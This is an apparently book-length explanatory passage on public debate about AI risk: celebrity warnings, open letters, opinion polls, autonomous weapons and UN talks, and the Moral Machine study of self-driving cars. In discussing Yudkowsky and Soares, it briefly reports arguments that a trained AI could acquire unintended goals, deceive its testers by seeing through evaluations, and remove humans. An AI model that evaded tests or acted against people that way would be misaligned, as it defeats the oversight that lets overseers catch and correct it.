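Shermer, in *Apocalypse A.I*, sets Hawking's remark beside two others from the same months. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, answering questions on Reddit, said he agreed with Musk and was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". Gates expected machines to do many jobs for people first, without being superintelligent, and thought the worrying stage would come a few decades later.

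These opinions were less independent than they seemed. Musk had been reading Bostrom, and Gates was agreeing with Musk. Sophos' *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* (February 2015) said Oxford wasn't the first to draw attention to the threat, because Musk had already warned about it repeatedly, and quoted his remark to students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". But Musk had recommended a book by Bostrom, an Oxford professor, so the warning had come from Oxford before Musk repeated it.

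### Experts outside their field

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, compiled a chronology of such warnings in the press from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they have real expertise in one field and the public treats them as authorities in another. AI experts were mostly absent from the debate, and Galanos recommended that governments include them when making policy.

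*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) reports that proposals from 2016 for regulating AI and robots often cited Hawking. In 2018, Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, warned in *The Atlantic* that human society was unprepared for AI. Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister of Scotland, shared the article. Oren Etzioni, the AI researcher who had polled his colleagues about superintelligence, asked Kissinger whether he would like to hear Etzioni's thoughts about the Vietnam War.

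Etzioni's joke does not answer Kissinger's argument, and the general complaint about expertise does not answer the arguments it is aimed at either. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, said much the same as Hawking and put his name to the same article. The newspaper left him out of the headline, so AI experts were absent partly because editors preferred a celebrity. Galanos acknowledges Russell's support for Hawking and also describes researchers who disagreed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it made no sense to regulate AI over a threat that nobody could foresee. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Kissinger's story "old and overblown".

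LeCun attributed his colleagues' silence to the same concern for credibility that had kept earlier researchers quiet. Staying silent is sensible for each of them, but it leaves the subject to people who risk less by speaking.

It is hard to say how much the famous names changed policy. A chronology can show that officials cited Hawking after he spoke, but not whether he changed what they did. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points to US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 that do not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. These omissions contradict Galanos less than they seem to, because officials can discuss a worry and then set it aside. The White House did this in an October 2016 report on the future of AI, which mentioned superintelligence but concluded that it should have little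 effect on current policy.

A draft report to the European Parliament that year went further, warning that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and endanger "the survival of the species". The version Parliament adopted in 2017 still said AI might surpass people, but only in the long term, and dropped the line about survival. The warnings had probably put the subject on the agenda, but they had not yet led to much legislation.

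### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the Asilomar panel, measured press coverage of AI in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They started with more than three million articles that *The New York Times* had published since January 1986 and kept every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all.

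Fast and Horvitz then paid online workers 15 cents per task to read the paragraphs. Three workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any specific hopes or concerns it mentioned, such as better healthcare or people losing control of AI. The researchers averaged the ratings and counted a concern as present if at least one worker had ticked it.

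To check that rule, Fast and Horvitz reread every paragraph that at least one worker had marked as expressing concern about military uses, and found that 81% really did. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph eliminated the false positives but missed 41% of the genuine cases. They accepted some false positives because the specific concerns were so rare.

They found about two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control, though small in the 1980s, had more than tripled since then. Worry about jobs also rose sharply in the later years, while complaints that AI was making too little progress became less common after peaking in 1988.

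The tripling is less certain than the balance of optimism. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, or fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could change the figure for any one year. To check the trend, they used a program trained on the labelled newspaper paragraphs to analyse Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise. This is some evidence that the trend wasn't limited to one newspaper, although Reddit's users aren't typical of the public either.

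Hawking, Musk and Gates gave a push to coverage of AI that was already growing. It began to climb steeply in late 2009, almost five years before they spoke up. Fast and Horvitz note that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar panel. The press had also been making the concern sound more dramatic without the celebrities' help. The story's reporter described the panel's scientists as "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence", although the panel's own report was mostly reassuring.

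### What the letters asked for

Open letters let many people make the same claim at once. The 2015 letter from the Puerto Rico conference called for research, and another that year dealt with autonomous weapons. After ChatGPT appeared, the requests became much more demanding. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Tegmark, organised *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023 and the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released the *Statement on AI Risk* between the two.

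| Letter | What it asked for | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, imposed by governments if companies would not agree | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bill Gates, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
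| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon |

The effect of the March 2023 letter was the easiest to check because it called for a pause in training, and none of the leading companies paused. Musk himself had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month. The letter also combined worries about machine-made propaganda, the automation of fulfilling jobs and the loss of human control. Someone who cared about only one of these could sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people feared extinction. The organisers also did not verify every name at first, and LeCun had to deny that he had signed.

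The May 2023 statement was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not require signatories to stop any work, which is partly why company heads could sign it while continuing to train larger models. Lajoie and Sridhar, two AI researchers at the Université de Montréal, criticised it in an article that began by comparing the threat to a familiar Hollywood plot.

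But the objection about expertise had become much weaker. Hinton had helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks and had just left Google so he could speak freely. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos contrasted Hawking and Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI, with Hinton, who knew the subject. Hinton's expertise is relevant, though it doesn't make him a good forecaster.

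The statement also reached officials within four months of its publication. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated its words about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Hawking's warnings had reached the Parliament mainly through drafts and citations, whereas von der Leyen read this one out herself.

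The October 2025 statement made the strongest demand, but its target was the least clearly defined. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so no company had to stop selling a product, and the statement did not specify how to recognise forbidden research. The company heads who had signed the May 2023 statement did not sign this one. Signatories ranged from Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, which showed that the worry crossed party lines. The new signatories added little evidence about superintelligence, since few of them had any special knowledge of it.

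In July 2026 employees of AI companies published their own letter. Like company leaders, they can see unreleased systems, but they risk their careers by criticising an employer, so their signatures are harder to dismiss than a celebrity's. Many also own shares in the companies, which could bias their statements in either direction.

### A book and an essay

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The publisher advertised it with praise from the actor Stephen Fry and the economist Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank.

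Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers train a modern AI instead of writing its goals, and cannot simply inspect it to see what goals it has acquired. Training for one thing can also produce a preference for another. For example, evolution favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. The book's authors then return to Yudkowsky's older argument about indifference, that a superintelligence with unintended goals would get rid of people, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. They want an international ban, with governments monitoring anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

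The early steps of the argument are fairly well supported, for example by the agent that learned to run to the coin's usual place, but the leap to everyone dying is not. It requires the system's stray goals to leave no room for people, and the system to be strong enough to win. Evolution is also an imperfect comparison, because it could not look ahead, while engineers can test a system and retrain it many times. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, much as Yudkowsky had in 2010, that a clever enough system will see through the tests. That might well happen, but it doesn't justify the certainty of their title.

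A year later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a milder appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei wants companies to continue more slowly and under closer watch, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

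The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees had prompted the essay, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed with slowing down. Von der Leyen then used the developers' warnings in her annual speech. According to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian outlet Digi24, she said that if the people building the technology were clear about the danger, Europe should be too.

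This repeated the pattern of 2014 with different speakers. Unlike Hawking, Amodei knows a great deal about building AI and runs a company that sells it, which is why some critics regard such warnings as marketing.

### General unease

Polls give some idea of how much of this reached the public, but their questions differ. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Someone who dislikes automated customer service can answer "more concerned" without having thought about extinction.

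Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 for *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The table shows the percentage in each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
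| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all the overall increase came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT spread and both 2023 letters appeared, so these figures don't show how much of it came from the warnings and how much from people trying the product. Since then the total has barely moved. The rise from 50% to 52% may be chance, because the latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

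The total stayed steady, but after 2023 concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs is a likely reason for the increase among younger adults. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

The public is also less optimistic about AI than experts are. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts.

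### Fear of extinction

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Asked directly about the risk of AI destroying humanity, 17% thought it would almost certainly happen, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one.

Those figures add up to 63%, which Landymore (2026) reported under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But someone who sees a moderate risk is not necessarily terrified, and without that group the total is 37%. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning. An AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, might reasonably choose it. The 17% who think destruction is almost certain are much further from most researchers' estimates.

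Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. The Ukrainian outlet Irtafax, in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), gives a margin of error of 2.2 points per country. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, depending on the country. Across the six countries, including the United States, an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain. The American figure was 17%, so the average for the other five was about 11%.

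The poll also asked whether to pause AI development. Digi24 wrote that a majority of adults in the United States, Canada and Europe wanted a pause, but the figures in its article range from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. A smaller share, between 30% and 40%, wanted development to continue.

The answers a poll offers matter here. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, let Americans choose slowing down as well as stopping. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it.

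In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is higher than Politico's 63%, but people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. When the pollsters asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Much of the fear in these polls is therefore about human misuse, which doesn't require superintelligence or loss of control.

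Fear of extinction has probably grown over the past decade, though no poll cited here used the same question throughout. In 2015 the British Science Association reported that about one in three people in Britain saw AI as a threat to humanity. In Politico's later poll, almost two thirds of British adults saw at least a moderate risk. Politico's question was easier to agree with, and people answered it in a week when AI executives were in the news warning about their own products, so some of the difference may not last.

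Fear of extinction is only one reason people oppose AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* notes that opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, is even more widespread than fear of extinction, and treats the two as separate. A person who objects to a data centre near her home may be worried about her electricity bill.

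## Drones and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon needs only a sensor, a warhead and a rule for deciding what to attack, so it can kill the wrong person without being superintelligent. Campaigners could therefore point to weapons that armies already owned or were building. By 2014 they had persuaded governments to discuss the subject at the United Nations, nine years before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In November 2026 those governments were still arguing over whether to negotiate a treaty.

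### From remote control to target selection

The simplest case is a remotely piloted drone, which isn't autonomous because people control its weapons. The American Predator first fired missiles in combat in 2001. Its crew might sit thousands of kilometres away, but they watched the video and decided whether to shoot.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area looking for a target, then dives at it and explodes. The Israeli Harop sends video to an operator, who chooses the target. The older Harpy searches for signals from enemy radar and attacks the source without an operator's approval. By the definition used here, the Harpy is already an autonomous weapon, although it recognises only one kind of target. AI extends the range of targets, because a neural network trained on examples can recognise tanks, trucks or people in camera images.

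| Weapon | What people decide | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The target and the moment of attack | How to hold its course |
| Loitering munition with an operator | The target, from live video | How to search and how to dive |
| Drone that homes in by itself at the end | The target, before the radio link fails | The last stretch of the flight |
| Loitering munition that hunts alone | The area, the time and the type of target | Which object to attack |

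A person makes a decision in every row, but with each row they know less about what the weapon will hit. An officer who releases a Harpy-like weapon over open sea for ten minutes can be fairly sure of the result. If she releases one over a town for six hours, a school bus may enter the area after she has made her last decision.

Military writers say that a person is "in the loop" if the weapon waits for their approval, "on the loop" if it acts unless someone stops it, and "out of the loop" if nobody can stop it. Being on the loop may not help much when there are only seconds to act. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot air defence batteries wrongly classified a British Tornado and a US Navy jet as missiles. The Patriot crews did not catch the errors in time, and three airmen died.

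### The campaign

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a judge on the British television show *Robot Wars*, wrote in *The Guardian* in August 2007 that armies planned to let machines decide whom to kill, and he called for international rules. The same year, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* who would be to blame when such a machine committed a war crime. In 2009 the two men founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Officials found them easier to understand than people who wrote about superintelligence on mailing lists, because they held university posts and proposed a familiar remedy, an arms treaty.

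In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, which had already helped to win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, published *Losing Humanity* with a Harvard law clinic. The report called for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which required weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

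The directive allowed senior officials to approve weapons outside the routine categories, so it isn't a ban, though journalists have often described it as one. The Pentagon did not define "appropriate", and a 2023 revision kept the phrase.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in 2013. In May 2014, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The CCW is a 1980 treaty to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they used it to ban blinding lasers before any army had widely adopted them, and campaigners hoped for a similar early ban on autonomous weapons.

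Many AI researchers joined calls for a ban on autonomous weapons in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Bart Selman, who had found his colleagues divided about superintelligence, thought they could agree on a ban. The signatories wanted to outlaw offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They expected such weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because, unlike nuclear weapons, they would not require rare materials. Bill Joy had made the same comparison with nuclear weapons in 2000. The researchers were well qualified to judge whether the weapons were feasible, but had no special knowledge of how governments would respond.

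Their best-known publicity was *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Stuart Russell and the institute showed at the UN in Geneva in November 2017. In it, palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and fire small explosive charges into their heads. Unknown attackers use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students.

Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive, replied that no government was mass-producing such drones to kill civilians and that people could defend themselves with jamming or nets. Russell and his colleagues answered that the components already existed and that defences would not protect everyone. The war in Ukraine has since supported parts of both positions. Cheap drones have killed enormous numbers of people there, and soldiers hang nets over roads to stop them. But people still choose most of the targets, and swarms that hunt individuals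 by their faces still exist only in fiction.

### Could a machine obey the laws of war better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought that autonomous weapons might save civilians. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot would not want revenge for a dead friend, Arkin argued, and it would not have to shoot first to protect itself. It could wait for better evidence, even if waiting meant that the enemy destroyed it.

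He also designed a program to enforce the rules, which he called an "ethical governor". One part of the robot proposes an attack, and the governor checks it before the weapon can fire. The governor first blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition, then checks that the robot's orders call for the attack, and finally looks for a weapon and firing position that would cause less harm to civilians. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery was protected.

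The simulation supplied the information that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery, which a real robot would have to find out for itself. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and the difference often depends on what people intend. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running towards a soldier because her children are playing nearby with toy guns. A machine might detect armed figures and someone charging at it without understanding the scene as a soldier might.

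Even a machine that is usually right could kill many civilians. Suppose, for illustration, that a town of 1,000 people includes 100 fighters, and a machine classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would pick out 90 of the fighters and 90 of the 900 civilians, so half the people it attacked would be civilians. A soldier who was right 80% of the time would pick out 80 fighters and 180 civilians. The machine would do better than the soldier, as Arkin hoped, but would still attack an unacceptable number of civilians.

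Machines also make more similar errors than people do. Two soldiers may read the same scene differently, but ten thousand drones running the same software could all make the same mistake on the same day.

Proportionality is harder to turn into a program. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive" compared with the expected military advantage, but the two have no common unit. Destroying a bridge might justify a risk to bystanders on the morning of an offensive but not the next day, when the army no longer needs to stop anyone crossing it. Software can estimate how many people a bomb will kill, but someone must still judge the military value of destroying the bridge.

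Sparrow objected that no one could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon made a mistake. The programmer may have warned that mistakes were possible, the commander may have had no way to predict the one that occurred, and punishing the machine is pointless. One reply is to blame the commander for launching something unpredictable, as a court might blame an officer who fires blindly into a village. That works for reckless commanders, but not for one who uses a weapon with an excellent record that makes a rare error. Ordinary missiles malfunction too, though, and the law doesn't require a guilty person for every accident. The gap in accountability is therefore a weaker reason for a complete ban than the difficulty of getting a machine to judge intentions or proportionality.

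Arkin wanted to use autonomous weapons only where they did better than soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until someone could show that they did. Image recognition has improved greatly since he wrote, which weakens the objection that machines can't see well enough, but it helps them much less to judge why a person is running.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down forces loyal to the general Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

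The passage went almost unnoticed for two months, until *New Scientist* reported that drones "may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". The *New York Post* left out the "may" and wrote that a killer drone had "hunted down a human target" without being told to. If the drone did attack by itself, it did so because people had launched it in that mode, and nobody had suggested that it acted against instructions.

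The panel did not identify any autonomous strike by date, place and victim. The fact that the Kargu-2 was programmed to be able to attack without a link to its operator does not prove that one did, and the panel's wording does not make clear which weapon hit whom. The maker, STM, said that an operator had to press a button before the drone could attack. STM had a reason to play down the drone's autonomy once the story became embarrassing, but its earlier advertising, which praised that autonomy, is no better evidence of what happened in Libya.

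An autonomous attack is possible, and plausible where jamming had cut the radio links, but unproven. Even if one happened, it is doubtful that it was the first, because the Harpy, which attacks radar stations autonomously, had been on the market for decades, and radar stations usually have crews.

### Ukraine, Gaza, Sudan and Iran

Jamming is also the main reason for autonomy in Ukraine. Most small attack drones depend on a radio link, which the enemy tries to jam as the drone approaches. A drone that can follow a target by camera doesn't need the link for the final approach. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) notes that many drones in the war have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres. If the operator has already chosen the target, the AI is only steering, and the Pentagon would class the drone as semi-autonomous.

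Claims of full autonomy come mostly from manufacturers. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had found and attacked Russian vehicles on a small scale without human oversight. Outsiders could not verify this, and such claims help a drone company win customers. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, but makers still expect a person to decide whether to strike.

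Campaigners' detailed claims about autonomous weapons are more modest than their slogans. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts, but not widely. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the same week that "killer robots are already here". Both statements can be true, but readers who see only Tegmark's are likely to imagine far more such weapons than anyone has documented.

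A person can also give the order to attack without exercising much judgement. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew that about 10% of the names were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names were mistakes. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined every target independently. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon by any usual definition, since people approved the attacks, but a 20-second check leaves little room for judgement.

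The same doubt applies to very fast bombing campaigns. The Romanian channel Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying *The Guardian*, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war there, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many work at once and planners may have prepared the list months earlier. An investigator would need records of who reviewed each target, and for how long, to know how much people decided.

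Drones can do great harm without full autonomy. In Sudan, drone strikes caused more than 80% of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited by Mother Jones. Some of those strikes used semi-autonomous drones, but the figure covers drones of every kind. A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop a ruthless operator from attacking civilians with a remotely piloted drone.

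### What governments agreed in 2026

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote took place in the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, and the resolution called for governments to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions put pressure on governments but do not bind them.

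The detailed work happened in the CCW, where a group of government experts had spent three years on a text. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a version that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that before the agreement, the United States and Russia weakened the text by forcing out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI.

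Human Rights Watch listed other losses, according to *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* in the Cypriot outlet Politis. The final text no longer mentions how reliable, predictable or explainable the weapons should be. It refers only to the law of war, not to international law as a whole, which leaves out human rights law. Still, governments accepted that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgement. This is a real concession from states that want these weapons, although each can decide for itself what counts as control.

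The CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November, was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal grew weaker during the week. Early on, most countries backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday night the supporters accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements instead of a protocol. At about two in the morning the text still included a promise to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia objected to those words too. By half past three the text no longer included prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

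The change of verb matters because governments that negotiate a protocol have accepted that the result will be law. Under the new mandate, experts have two years to draft a text and recommend what legal status it should have. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" and saying a binding agreement was still possible. But the International Committee of the Red Cross, long a guardian of the law of war, regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

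Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that funds efforts towards a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had stalled in bad faith while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States did not want a binding treaty either, and Russia's objections meant it did not have to block one alone.

The size of the majority is also uncertain. Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries that favoured negotiating binding rules in September, but Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) puts the number at around 100 in November. Antena 3 lists European and NATO countries among those willing to support a new protocol, but then names Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding one. Governments sacrifice little by voting for a resolution in New York,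 so the 163 votes there are a poor guide to how many would give up a weapon.

### Companies and the Pentagon

Without a treaty, some limits on military AI have come from the companies that sell it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

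A year later, Anthropic had a more serious dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said current AI was not reliable enough to choose targets without people. At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, a measure normally aimed at foreign suppliers. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon that Sam Altman said kept people responsible for the use of force.

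Anthropic was willing to have Claude used in war, and according to Mother Jones, the Pentagon has used it in the war against Iran. The company objected to one use because it thought the model wasn't reliable enough, and might drop the objection if the model improved. The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument, that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But that argument is more convincing when governments have set rules, and the same administration was resisting binding rules in Geneva.

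### Why there is a forum but no treaty

Autonomous weapons reached the UN quickly because governments already had a convention for adding rules on new weapons, the ban on blinding lasers was a precedent, and Human Rights Watch had experience from earlier campaigns. Diplomats did not have to accept a theory about superintelligence to see why a machine that picks its own targets might be a problem.

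A treaty is very hard to reach under the same convention, because it works by consensus and a single country can block a decision. Its members have banned no further weapon since blinding lasers, though they adopted a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions in 2003. *The Guardian*, as relayed by Antena 3, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

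Lasers were also easier to ban because they had little military value and an inspector could recognise one. Autonomy is very valuable against jamming, and it may be only a software setting. A drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that does not, so a government that gave up autonomous attacks would find it hard to check that its enemies had done the same. Vinge's argument that nobody would stop applies well here. The delay has made a ban harder to agree, because more countries now make or use these weapons than in 2014 and have something to lose from one.

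Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the slower Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments that wanted to ban landmines did this and signed their own treaty in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch points out that countries can agree on a treaty in 15 months, and Løvold thinks supporters should now leave the CCW process. They could probably agree on a strong treaty, but Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly not join.

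Such a treaty might still discourage those countries by making the weapons disreputable, as the landmine treaty did for a while. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. An army facing that kind of threat would also have the most reason to want a drone that keeps going after the enemy has jammed its radio.

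## Self-driving cars, connected devices and smart infrastructure

Like an autonomous weapon, a self-driving car can kill someone without a person making the decision. In the 2010s, much of the public debate about these cars concerned whom they should save when they could not save everyone. Then a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and investigators found that its software had never classified her as a person.

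### A puzzle about whom to save

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and its driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. In June 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a version of this online as the Moral Machine, with a driverless car whose brakes had failed. In one scenario, the car can either stay on course and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside. In each session, users saw 13 scenarios and clicked on the outcomes they preferred.

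*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The website mixed these in millions of combinations, so the researchers could estimate each factor's effect by averaging over the others. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones.

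That preference was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American countries. It also conflicted with a German ethics commission's 2017 advice that cars must not choose between people by age or other personal features.

People chose to visit the website, so the sample may not match any country's population, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. But a more representative sample would not make users' preferences good rules for cars. For example, users tended to save executives over homeless people, and few people would want a manufacturer to program that preference into a car.

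The main objection is that real crashes seldom pose such choices. The car would have to be unable to stop but still able to steer, and it would have to identify everyone involved and predict with certainty who would die on each path. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is unrealistic. An engineer who could give a car that much information would do better to use it to slow the car a few seconds earlier.

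They reply that society needs an agreed rule however rare the dilemmas are. This is true, but it doesn't make the rule urgent. Their better point is that in ordinary driving, cars constantly divide small risks between people. A car that passes between a cyclist and a lorry can leave more room on one side only by leaving less on the other. Designers have to decide how cars make this trade-off on every trip, but the website's questions did not cover it.

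### Six seconds in Tempe

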